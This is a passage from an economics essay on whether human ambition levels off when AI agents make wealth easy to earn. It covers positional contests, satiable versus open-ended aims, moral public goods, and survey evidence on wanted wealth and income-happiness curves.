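| Quadratic, b = 5 | $4.75m | $5.0m | $5.75m | $105m |

Without rivals, the last two people seek hardly any more wealth when agents reduce the effort required. When each has an equal rival, the same agents raise the wealth they seek about 44-fold and 18-fold, respectively. Each person's effort on the contest still reduces her utility by a quarter of a unit, with or without the agents, because larger bids offset all the effort the agents spare her.

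Rivals for a zero-sum prize of fixed value still stop here, but their stopping point keeps rising as effort gets easier. If each unit of effort instead adds a fraction r to existing wealth, and r is more than four times k, neither rival ever has a reason to stop, provided they keep pace with each other. If one held her spending fixed, the other would find further spending less and less useful and would eventually ease off.

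### What the example assumes

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the value of winning stays the same as people get richer. If that value is instead inversely proportional to wealth (v = 1/w), the person with the reciprocal curve spends 17% at every level of wealth, and the logarithmic person's share drops from 20% at $1m to 0.25% at $100m. The value of winning probably falls when the prize is money, or something money can easily buy, because rich people have less use for it. That reason doesn't apply when the prize is rank itself, because growth doesn't raise people's average rank.

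The result also depends on the contestants having equal wealth. If one has a hundred times as much as the other and both have logarithmic utility, each spends only about 1% of her wealth, because the outcome is nearly settled. Spending rises when rivals are close in wealth, so a leader who is far ahead can spend little until someone catches up. The example also assumes that the two cannot agree to spend less. Frank defends taxing positional spending partly because a tax makes everyone cut back together, so nobody loses their place.

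Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, tested Hirsch's prediction with a different model and found the same dividing line. In their model, people value both their own consumption and its ratio to the average, but everyone is identical, so nobody ends up above average. When utility is logarithmic, the direct benefit of another dollar and its benefit through status fall at the same rate as income rises, so the share that comes through status stays constant. This is because richer people get less from further consumption, but it also takes more money to stand out in a rich society. The status share grows with income only if the direct benefit of consumption falls faster than it does under logarithmic utility.

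Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26 would put people slightly above the threshold at which status matters more as they get richer, as Hirsch argued. If status initially provided half the benefit of an extra dollar, it would provide about 77% after consumption had risen a hundredfold. This is only an illustration, because the estimate already includes some benefit from status.

Brekke and colleagues see no general reason to expect less status-seeking in poor societies than in rich ones. They cite the potlatch of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, at which chiefs gave away or burned blankets and canoes to outdo their rivals.

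### Contest goods

People may have to compete even if they don't care about status. Trammell's essay on labor for Forethought discusses contest goods, which people buy to win a competition and whose usefulness depends on what rivals spend. Trammell lists arms, hacking and cybersecurity, legal services, marketing, evangelism and beauty products. An owner who doesn't care about status still needs good lawyers if a competitor sues her, much as Hobbes's moderate man needed more power to keep what he had.

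In Trammell's central case, a good matters to each buyer as a share of the total supply. When everyone's holdings double, an extra unit is worth half as much, as with logarithmic utility, so the good keeps a constant share of spending. In other cases, its share of spending can fall or rise, depending on how supply affects the competition for position.

In lawsuits, the value of additional legal work may fall faster than its supply grows. Once both sides have spent enough, the strength of the evidence and arguments may decide the result, and more lawyers would hardly help. The share of spending that goes to lawyers would then shrink as legal work became abundant.

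War may have the opposite effect. When armies are small, luck sometimes lets the weaker side win, but with very large forces, luck might matter so little that whoever spends most is almost certain to win. A little extra spending would then be worth as much as ever to equally matched sides, however large their arsenals had grown, and military spending could take a growing share of the economy. Trammell offers both cases as suppositions, without measurements for either.

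The two-person example can reproduce them if the odds of winning are (x/y) raised to the power d, where a higher d makes spending more decisive. With logarithmic utility, each person then spends d/(4 + d) of her wealth, which is 2% when d is 0.1, 20% when it is 1, and 33% when it is 2. In Trammell's lawsuit, d falls as spending grows, and in his war it rises. Rules can also change d. For example, a court that limits the length of filings makes it harder for the richer side to win by writing more.

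### Status goods when AI is abundant

Several recent forecasts predict that an AI-rich economy will shift toward goods that confer status or come from a particular person. Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), compares this to the decline of farming, from about 40% of American jobs in 1900 to less than 2% today. Farms became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of past shifts of this kind, and changes in relative prices for the rest.

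Imas expects that if AI makes most products cheap, spending will move to the "relational sector", where people pay partly for the human provider. American household data fit this pattern. In 2022 the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas argues that desires for status and exclusivity are especially hard to satisfy because they depend on comparison with others, and supports this with experiments on exclusive goods, but adds that limited time may still impose a ceiling.

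Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect some human work to move into areas that machines cannot easily measure, where value comes from status, human connection and coordination. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, predict that buyers will pay a premium for work they can verify as human. They distinguish this premium from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price makes people want a good more. Studies have found premiums for goods labeled as human-made, but McGurk and Khachaturov say nobody has yet systematically documented a Veblen effect in AI-saturated markets.

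Trammell disagrees with part of this. In a reply under Imas's essay, he points out that the rich have apparently spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive a tiny share of total spending. He thinks this is mostly because people kept inventing other things to buy. Forethought puts the whole of arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of American GDP. Some of the disagreement is about what to count, since Imas includes teaching, care and hospitality and arrives at nearly 50 million American workers. Trammell also expects rich people to compete partly by owning sports teams, media outlets and other prestigious assets, which need not employ many people.

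Even if Imas is right about spending, much of it may have little to do with rank. Someone who pays for a human therapist probably wants a person to talk to, and would be just as satisfied if everyone else had one. Demand for such services doesn't necessarily create more work for AI agents. The link to ambition is stronger for things that only a few people can have, such as the last free table at a famous chef's restaurant. Buyers must outbid each other for these, which gives them a reason to keep earning after they have run out of other things to buy.

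Abundance doesn't always intensify such bidding, though. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply, such as land in a desirable place, and one other resource. Automation raises the price of the fixed good only if people spend less in total on the automated one, which happens when the parameter ρ for the automated good is above 1. When ρ is below 1, people buy so much more of the automated good that they have less left to bid for the fixed one. In Song's simulations, the price of the fixed good fell by 3.7 when ρ was 0.6, stayed the same when it was 1, and rose by 7.1 when it was 1.8.

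Logarithmic utility is therefore the dividing line in the two-person contest, in Brekke and colleagues' model and in Song's. All three models assume that the marginal value of money spent on whatever is scarce or positional falls only in inverse proportion to wealth. If rank matters less to people once they are comfortable, all three could be wrong for the same reason.

### Choosing another contest

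People can partly choose whom they compete with, which Frank has called choosing the right pond. In his account of employment, workers who care a lot about local rank can join firms where they will be near the top and accept less pay than their output would justify, while workers who care less can take the lower positions and be paid more than their output would justify. Pay within a firm then varies less than productivity does. Frank says this pattern is common, though unions and ideas of fairness could also produce it. A successful lawyer can similarly move from a big city to a small town, where her existing wealth makes her one of the richest residents.

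Frank also argues that it can be hard to leave a pond because many rewards depend on relative spending, even for people who feel no envy. A family that stops competing for houses may have to send its children to a worse school. Veblen would add that people who move up start comparing themselves with a richer class. For someone who wants the largest company in the market, the pond is the market itself, and redefining it as a smaller niche would mean giving up the original goal.

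Another reply is that a society has many hierarchies. A middling accountant may be the best player in her chess club and a respected figure at her church. Veblen himself allowed that war and statecraft might still earn higher honours than wealth. He also noticed that very religious people can keep their self-respect when their neighbours look down on them, although he said they relied instead on the approval of a supernatural witness.

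Adding hierarchies creates more first places but doesn't necessarily reduce striving. Suppose a hundred equally rich people with logarithmic utility compete for a single prize. Each spends about 1% of her wealth, since nobody has much chance of winning. If they split into fifty pairs and each pair competes for an equally valuable prize, each person spends 20%, because everyone is now in a close race. Spending falls below the original 1% only if the new prizes are worth much less than the original one. If they are worth a fiftieth as much, each person spends 0.5%.

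What a status contest rewards probably affects demand more than the number of contests does. Rank in a chess club depends on talent and practice, so a player can't buy much of it or have an AI agent earn it for her. Someone who gets most of her status this way may be very ambitious and still have little use for another million dollars.

Some status also comes from being useful, as a town doctor's does, and this kind need not be zero-sum. But generosity can be competitive too. In the gift economies that Brekke and colleagues describe, a person who can't repay a gift loses prestige to the giver. A chief who competes by giving blankets away instead of burning them at least leaves other people warmer. Rewarding contribution therefore makes rivalry less wasteful, but it doesn't necessarily limit what rivals want, since someone who hopes to be known as the city's greatest benefactor can always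 use more money to give away.

These replies all concern the value of winning, v, which the two-person example set at 1. Vatiero notes that people prize a positional good only when most of their society agrees that it deserves high status. That agreement can change, as Keynes hoped it would for the accumulation of wealth. If admiration for wealth faded until v fell from 1 to 0.01, the person who needs only $5m for herself would seek about $6m with an agent's help, instead of $105m.

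## Aims that can use any amount of resources

The wants discussed so far were for things to enjoy, safety or status. Many people also want the world to be a certain way, whether or not they gain from it. For example, they may want a disease gone or a faith to spread. Such aims vary widely in how many resources they could use, and this has little to do with how selfish they are.

| | Possible to finish | Open-ended |
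|---|---|---|
| For oneself | A house by the sea | As many copies of oneself as possible |
| For other people | A well for one village | A cure for every disease |
| For a cause | A new roof for the church | A world that shares the faith and never loses it |

Someone who wants to cure every disease could find a use for any amount of money, because new infections keep appearing, rare diseases remain after the common ones have gone, and another laboratory could always bring the next cure a little sooner. The missions that AI companies publish are often open-ended in this way. Calling a goal open-ended is therefore not a criticism, and a thoroughly selfish person can have a finite goal, such as owning a house by the sea.

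### Satiable and hungry values

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses the term "resource-satiable" for values that a very rich society could almost fully satisfy with a small fraction of its income. One example is a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, which would take only 5% of world output if the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings. In another example, a planner cares mainly about consumers who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. She permits factory farming while her country is poor but starts to discourage it once the country is rich enough. A planner who cares less about animals does so later, and one who doesn't care at all never does. The paper concludes that in an extremely rich world, whether people are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

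In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) contrasts satiable goals with "resource-hungry" ones. He considers human values quite satiable because people would much rather be sure of one galaxy for their purposes than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Bostrom and colleagues had made a similar point about power, arguing that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

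These choices show diminishing returns, which don't imply a ceiling. Someone with mixed motives might choose the same way. Suppose that having any galaxy is worth 1 to her, and each galaxy is worth another 0.01. The sure galaxy is then worth 1.01 to her and the gamble 0.02. She looks very satiable in this test, even though she would always value another galaxy.

### The argument from abundance

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, bases an argument on mixed motives of this kind. It assumes that advanced AI will make the people who decide how society goes millions or even billions of times richer than people today. It also argues that most people want some things for themselves and some for others, and that their wants for themselves are satisfied quickly, while their wants for others are satisfied slowly or not at all. People spend each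 dollar where they value it most, so while they are poor they spend it on themselves. Once they are rich enough, they value another dollar spent on others more than another dollar spent on themselves. From then on, nearly all further wealth goes to others, even if the concern for them was weak to begin with.

Trammell's essay on labor for Forethought contains a formula that shows how one such concern can take over. It describes a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, at a time when one unit of capital can produce one happy artificial mind. She values each mind at α units of her own utility, where α is less than 1. She has K units of capital and spends a fraction p of them on making minds. If we leave out the goods that only human workers can provide, her utility is

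αpK + 10(1 − e^(−(1−p)K)).

The first term is linear, meaning it rises in direct proportion to what she spends on minds. The second has a ceiling of 10. If she already spends c units on herself, spending one more on herself adds 10e^(−c), while spending it on minds always adds α. The two are equal when c = ln(10/α), which is 3.0 if α is 0.5. She therefore keeps three units for herself, however rich she is, and spends the rest on minds. The rest is 40% of a fortune of 5 units, 97% of a fortune of 100 and 99.7% of a fortune of 1,000. If α is only a millionth, her concern for minds is half a million times weaker, but she keeps only 16 units for herself and still spends 84% of a fortune of 100 on minds.

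But the result for weak concerns depends heavily on the exponential curve. We can replace Trammell's second term with one in which another unit of her own consumption adds 10/c^ρ, where ρ is the curvature economists estimate from surveys. The table shows how much she then keeps before spending anything on minds.

| Value of each mind, α | Exponential | ρ = 2 | ρ = 1.26 | Logarithmic, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
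| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 11 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 32 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 3,200 | 360,000 | 10,000,000 |

The linear term eventually dominates in every column. But at Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26, someone with the weakest concern for others would have to become extraordinarily rich before that concern affected her spending at all. The argument from abundance is much more reliable for people who care a fair amount about others than for those who hardly care.

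A linear aim also changes the point at which people stop working for more. In the earlier example, a person with an exponential curve stopped at $1.4m, or at $6.0m once an AI agent had made effort a hundred times less burdensome. Suppose that she also has a cause, and that each million she gives to it is worth 0.01 to her. Without the agent, the effort of earning a million lowers her utility by 0.25, so she does nothing for the cause and still stops at $1.4m. With the agent, that effort lowers her utility by only 0.0025, which is less than the 0.01 she gets from giving the million away, so she has no reason to stop, even though people who knew her before she had the agent would have thought her ambition modest.

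### Self-interest without a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of the argument from abundance. They think that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go to whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns. They doubt that these preferences will be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, or want ever more shrines to their own image. People could also keep competing for position at this scale, for example by wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

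A longer life is the most ordinary of these aims. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that returns to wealth may diminish less in future if money can buy more time, rather than entertainments that nobody has time for. Trammell also lists years of life among the things people may be extremely far from having enough of, along with changes to the brain that would let a person feel more wellbeing at once.

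A simple calculation supports this up to a point. Suppose each extra year of life requires $1m of treatment, and spending another c million dollars during that year gives it a value of 1 − e^(−c). Very high spending on any one year adds little value, so a person does best to spend about $2.15m a year in total and buy as many years as she can. Doubling her fortune then doubles the extra years she can buy, so her utility rises linearly with her wealth even though the value of each year has a ceiling.

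But this ignores investment. At a 5% return, a fortune of about $43m would pay for such years indefinitely, and a larger fortune would not buy more of them. So a person who wants to live for a very long time may have nearly enough with a sum some people already own, provided the returns last and nobody takes her money. Copies are different, because a richer person can have more of them alive at once.

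An ideal can be linear without being good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may hold a moral view without wanting to find out whether it is right. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, and people might use AI advisers in the same way. Someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to honor a single religion would then have very capable help and no reason to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends than today, but not necessarily most of them, partly because billionaires now give away only around 6% of what their wealth could earn.

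### Weak ideals

A blunter forecast is that people with obedient AI systems will mostly raise their own consumption and that of their families and friends. People in rich countries are already many times richer than their ancestors, but it is far from obvious that they give a larger share of their wealth to strangers. Many people dislike animal suffering and eat meat anyway. Employers hire workers to work for them, not for humanity, and people who buy AI agents will probably want the same. Even a perfectly obedient agent will not act on its user's ideals if she never gives it a task that serves them.

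The historical part of this case is weaker than it looks, because the past doesn't tell us whether people have small linear concerns. As the table of thresholds shows, someone with such a concern may give nothing to it until she is far richer than almost anyone has ever been. The meat example shows that people often set aside their ideals when these conflict with something they enjoy. Bostrom and colleagues' planner also sacrifices the animals' interests until she is rich enough to protect them.

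The forecast also bears on whether ambition levels off. If people care about little except their own comfort, and comfort has a ceiling, then their weak altruism is a reason to expect their ambition to level off. That expectation would be wrong if the value people get from private consumption keeps rising in proportion to their resources, if new goods keep raising the ceiling, or if people keep competing for rank.

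According to Forethought's essay on moral public goods, people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. They behave as if they set aside a fixed share for good causes, whatever it buys. Someone who valued the total amount of good in direct proportion would give a much larger share after learning this.

We would expect people to give a fixed share of their spending if they valued both their own consumption and their gifts logarithmically. With a weight of 97 on consumption and 3 on gifts, a person gives 3% of her spending whether she has $100,000 or $100bn. Giving never comes to dominate her spending, though she would always welcome more money for both purposes. Other people may give out of duty or for the pleasure of giving, and those motives can be fully satisfied, like any other.

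So a weak ideal may be a small linear concern that eventually dominates spending as wealth grows, a logarithmic one that always gets the same share, or a want that people soon satisfy. All three lead to small gifts at ordinary levels of wealth. It is hard to tell them apart from how people behave at those levels, although the indifference to price is evidence against the linear kind for most people.

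### Patience and risk

Linear aims could be rare among people and still direct a large share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one way this might happen. Someone who wants to help people in the distant future has more reason to save than someone who wants to enjoy her money now. If two people start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year, and one spends the return while the other reinvests it, the second has about 130 times as much after a century. But a person may be just as patient about her own future or about a mistaken ideology. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that savings may not have time to grow if people soon make the decisions that settle the future. Heirs may also use the money for other aims.

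Attitudes to risk could have the same effect faster. Forethought's essay on moral public goods suggests that people with diminishing returns may end up with few resources because they avoid risky strategies with high expected rewards. For example, if two hundred people each have one unit of wealth, the half who value wealth linearly might stake everything on a 1% chance of 150 units, while the cautious half decline. On average, one gambler wins and holds 60% of the group's wealth, and the other ninety-nine have nothing. Half the group still has linear aims, but only one of those people can now act on a large scale.

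### Trade between open-ended aims

People with open-ended aims don't have to fight over resources with people whose aims a limited amount can satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. If both sides instead valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, every galaxy that one side got would be a full loss to the other.

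People with different aims could still look for compromises. Forethought gives the example of two people with a galaxy each, one of whom cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. Each could make small changes to suit the other. But even if they found a way of life almost perfect by both standards, each would have two good galaxies instead of one, so trade could at most double what either gets.

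Much larger gains are possible if people also share an aim. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty, and it benefits all of them no matter who pays for it. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as flourishing civilizations, and doesn't care about simulations of other people. If they act separately, each uses her galaxy to simulate herself. If they all agree to build civilizations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, which makes her a thousand times better off.

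A second example includes ordinary needs. Ten billion people have $10,000 each. A person who spends x dollars on basics and y on simulations of herself, when everyone together spends g on the shared good, has a utility of

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

Acting alone, she spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on simulations, because beyond $400 another dollar of basics is worth less to her than a dollar of simulations. If everyone acts together, the whole group puts ten billion dollars into the shared good for each dollar she puts in. That is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Everyone then spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

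| | Her utility |
|---|---|
| Everyone acts alone | 260 |
| Everyone contributes | 505 |
| Everyone contributes except her | 755 |

As the bottom row shows, each person does best if all the others pay and she doesn't, so the agreement needs enforcement. Forethought considers taxation the method with the best record. It had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they have no reason to pay for it.

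The gains also depend on how many people hold the resources. With the numbers above, the shared good is worth funding only if at least five billion people contribute. If a few thousand people owned everything, they would go on simulating themselves, however well they cooperated. Forethought guesses, though it is very unsure, that people may care a few thousand or a few million times as much about their private aims as about shared ones. That would lower the number of contributors needed. People who set aside a fixed share for shared aims would not change their spending.

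People also don't always gain most from the most widely shared aim. Suppose one billion of the ten billion people belong to one nation, and they value a national project a hundred times as much as one for everybody. Each of them would then gain ten times as much by cooperating with their compatriots as by cooperating with the whole world.

Agreements like these could make open-ended aims far less dangerous to other people, but they don't make anyone want less. In the example with ten billion people, agreeing to share rather than acting alone doubles the value to each person of an extra dollar for everyone, from 0.025 to 0.05.

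## Surveys of how much people want and how satisfied wealth makes them

How many people have unlimited wants is partly an empirical question, and the simplest way to study it is to ask them. Most people name a limited sum when researchers ask how much money they want. Yet in comparisons of richer and poorer people, happiness keeps rising with income about as far as the data reach. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may feel slightly better with each rise in income and still see no point in pursuing another.

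### A lottery with equal odds

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people from 42 community samples in 33 countries on six continents how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that people might have chosen less money if they had pictured the long hours, risky investments or crimes it can take to get very rich, so the survey let them choose among hypothetical lotteries with the same chance of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100bn, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

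Between 8% and 39% of respondents, depending on the country, chose $100bn, which everyone should have chosen if everyone's wants were unlimited. In 86% of the countries a majority chose $10m or less, and in India and Russia a majority chose $1m or less.

The equal odds make this a strict test, because when money takes no effort to get, anyone whose utility keeps rising with wealth should take the largest prize, however little the last billion adds. Only someone with a satiation point would rather have $10m than $100bn. Taken literally, the answers mean that between 61% and 92% of respondents, depending on the country, have such a point below the top prize. An AI agent that did nearly all the work of getting rich would put the person directing it in much the same position as these respondents, choosing an amount without having to earn it.

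The answers may not show exactly how much people want. A winner could keep $10m and give the rest away, so wanting only $10m is not in itself a reason to turn down $100bn. Someone who turns it down may dread the attention and trouble it would bring, think it greedy to ask for more, or have answered a slightly different question, about how much her ideal life would cost. Because the choice is hypothetical, someone who wants to appear modest gives up no money by choosing $1m, and someone who chooses $100bn doesn't commit to working for it. Some of the people who chose $100bn may simply have seen no reason to take less.

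The question was also about the respondent's own life. A person who wants every disease cured might choose $10m for herself without thinking of the laboratories she could fund with $100bn.

The people who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education, socioeconomic status and a country's level of economic development made no meaningful difference, although the link with age was weaker in poorer countries. Since the survey compared people of different ages at one time, it can't show whether people want less as they get older or whether younger generations want more.

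Unlimited wants were more common in countries where people accept large differences in power and where life centres more on the group. Almost 40% of the Indonesian sample chose $100bn, compared with fewer than 20% of the British one. However, Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that few people in China had unlimited wants, despite the country's collectivism and acceptance of inequality.

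Respondents also said what they would most want to change if they won. Those who chose $100bn were more likely to say they would help others, yet they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other respondents did. Perhaps they were trying to make their choice sound respectable. But Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument from abundance also predicts this answer from people with ordinary values, because someone with $100bn soon runs out of things to buy for themselves.

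Most people in this survey have limited wants, but the minority who want far more could account for almost all the money wanted. If 20 people out of 100 want $100bn each and the other 80 want $10m each, the 20 account for 99.96% of the total. Even $10m for each of the world's eight billion people would come to $80,000tn, which is several hundred times what the world produces in a year. An economy would therefore have to grow for a very long time to satisfy even the people whose wants are limited.

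### Easterlin's ten goods

Some economists replied that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked existing evidence that wants are insatiable, as Bain recounts in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. The evidence came from the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used a large American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Respondents said which of ten goods, including a vacation home, a second car, nice clothes and travel, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin found that as people's incomes rose, they acquired more of the goods but still wanted about two more than they had.

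Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, thought this rested on odd choices. Some analyses used only people of a certain age in a certain year, without a clear reason, and some used education as a stand-in for income although respondents had reported their incomes. Others treated statistically insignificant results as significant. When Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed the same survey with all 11,865 participants, they found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer of them on average.

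Bain reports that the paper had trouble getting published. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything people might want. He calls this a double standard, since journals had accepted the same list from Easterlin. He has a point, but the objection is sound against both his work and Easterlin's. Someone who already owns nine of the ten goods can want at most one more, so the gap has to shrink near the top of the list, even if she wants many things that aren't on it. The third of respondents who wanted nothing more from the list may also have wanted other things.

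The two sides may also be describing different things. Easterlin's claim is about how people's wants change as their incomes grow, whereas the reanalysis compares richer and poorer people. Richer people could have fewer unfulfilled wants than poorer people at any moment even if each person's wants kept growing.

Broader questions in the same survey avoid the problem of the short list. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, and about half wanted a job that paid much more than average. The share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire isn't a fixed part of human nature, whatever caused the rise. Bain links it to cuts in public services under Ronald Reagan, which left people more dependent on their own money. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years, including how much the rich earned.

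Reviewers also objected that insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics and that overturning it would take very strong evidence. Bain answers that nobody has shown him strong evidence for the principle either. One journal editor, a professor of economics, rejected the paper for nearly the opposite reason, writing that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain concludes that textbooks are teaching something their own profession thinks is false. A kinder reading is that most economic models only require people to want somewhat more than they can currently afford. That is true of nearly everyone with a budget, but it is little evidence of what they would want with $10m.

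### The plateau at $75,000

Far more studies measure how people feel than how much they want. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) distinguished emotional well-being, the quality of everyday experience, from life evaluation, which is what people think about their lives as a whole. Using more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup telephone poll, they found that life evaluation rose with income throughout, while emotional well-being rose only up to a household income of about $75,000 a year. The finding became widely known, and it seemed to put the point of "enough" well within reach of the middle class.

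The psychologist Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used an app to ask 33,391 employed American adults, at random moments of the day, how they felt right then on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across 1.7 million answers, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that.

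Killingsworth suspected that Kahneman and Deaton's result came from their questions. They had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether a person had felt happy for much of it. More than 80% of better-off people gave the most positive answer, so the scale could not show whether some of them were happier than others. In Killingsworth's data, only 5.5% of answers were at the top of the scale.

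### A straight line on a stretched scale

When happiness plotted against the logarithm of income forms a rising straight line, happiness keeps rising with income without a plateau, but by sharply less for each extra dollar. Incomes of $20,000, $60,000 and $180,000 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis because each is three times the one before. The straight line therefore means that the difference in happiness between incomes of $20,000 and $60,000 is the same as between $60,000 and $180,000, although the first gap is $40,000 a year and the second is $120,000.

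This is the logarithmic curve discussed earlier, with happiness in place of utility. In Killingsworth's data, median happiness is about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or about 1.2 points for each doubling of income. The table shows what this rate implies, with the last two rows extrapolating beyond most or all of the incomes he observed.

| Household income | Points gained from another $10,000 | Points gained from doubling |
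|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| $200,000 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| $2m | 0.009 | 1.2 |
| $20m | 0.0009 | 1.2 |

If satisfaction truly plateaued, both columns would fall to zero at some income, but only the middle column shrinks. On a graph with plain dollars along the bottom, the line would climb steeply and then look almost flat. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, trace many claims of satiation to a quick look at graphs like that. They compared average life satisfaction in 155 countries and tested whether its link with income weakens above $15,000 per person. The link was slightly stronger among the richer countries. Within countries, they also found no income beyond which the link disappeared.

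The line can't rise forever, because the scale stops at 100. But someone who earns $85,000, the median income in Killingsworth's sample, and scores 65 would reach 100 only at about $30tn a year, roughly what the whole American economy produces.

Happiness depends weakly on income. Income had a correlation of only 0.09 with momentary feelings and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Kahneman and Deaton's estimates imply that a fourfold difference in income affects happiness about as much as whether it is the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

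### The rivals work together

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) measured how happiness changed with income across the happiness distribution, rather than only on average. For example, they found the happiness level that the unhappiest 15% of each income group fell below, and measured how that level changed with income. The table gives the slopes for the less happy, in happiness points per unit of log income.

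| Point in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappiest 5% | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| Unhappiest 15% | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| Unhappiest 25% | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| Unhappiest 35% | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the unhappiest 15%, happiness rose quickly up to $100,000 and hardly at all above that. The paper suggests that money can remove some causes of misery but not others, such as bereavement or clinical depression. In the middle of the distribution the relationship stayed linear, and among the happiest 30% the slope seemed to get steeper at high incomes. Kahneman and Deaton saw a plateau because their questions had in effect measured unhappiness.

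Two later analyses of the same data contradict this finding in opposite directions. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, pointed out that the joint paper had taken its $100,000 threshold from the older study rather than the new data. When he estimated the threshold from the new data, it came out at around $200,000, and above it happiness was flat for everyone, including the happiest. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, also criticized the choice of threshold. The joint paper's method allows a sudden jump in happiness at the threshold, and the fitted line for the unhappiest did jump there. Using a smooth curve instead, Arslan found no strong evidence that happiness levels off, even among the unhappiest.

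Arslan seems to be right. Bennedsen's method allows the same kind of jump, and the data he used put incomes into 15 bands, only three of which lie above $200,000. A flat line through three points is weak evidence of a plateau, especially when only about 9% of the sample earned that much. Bennedsen himself calls for more research before firm conclusions are drawn. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) applied algorithms that can fit a curve of any shape to German, British and American survey data. The resulting income curves followed the logarithmic one. But the German and British curves stop at household incomes of 180,000 euros or pounds, so they don't show what happens among the rich.

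### Employees and millionaires

Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's sample, about 400 people, had household incomes above $500,000. To study richer people, he published a further analysis in 2024 that compared the life satisfaction of the workers in his sample with that of two wealthy groups from earlier studies. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money happiness researcher finds* (2024), the wealthy groups scored between 5.5 and 6 out of 7. People earning about $100,000 a year scored about 4.6, and the lowest earners just above 4. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Killingsworth's business school, reports that the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was almost three times the gap between middle and low earners.

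That difference is very large for this field, and it would be strong evidence against a plateau if the groups were otherwise alike, but they probably weren't. One wealthy group came from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. In 2018, later researchers knew of only one such sample, 49 people on the 1983 list who were each worth more than $125m, so "billionaires", the term in some headlines, is loose. The other group appears to come from a survey analysed by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. CBS News gives the group's wealth as $3m to $7.9m, the same range as the survey's median band.

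| | Killingsworth's employees | Donnelly and colleagues' first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 33,391 | 2,129 |
| Where they lived | United States | 17 countries |
| Median age | 33 | 45–54 |
| Share of men | 36% | 70% |
| Median yearly income | $85,000 (household) | $100,000–$149,999 (individual) |

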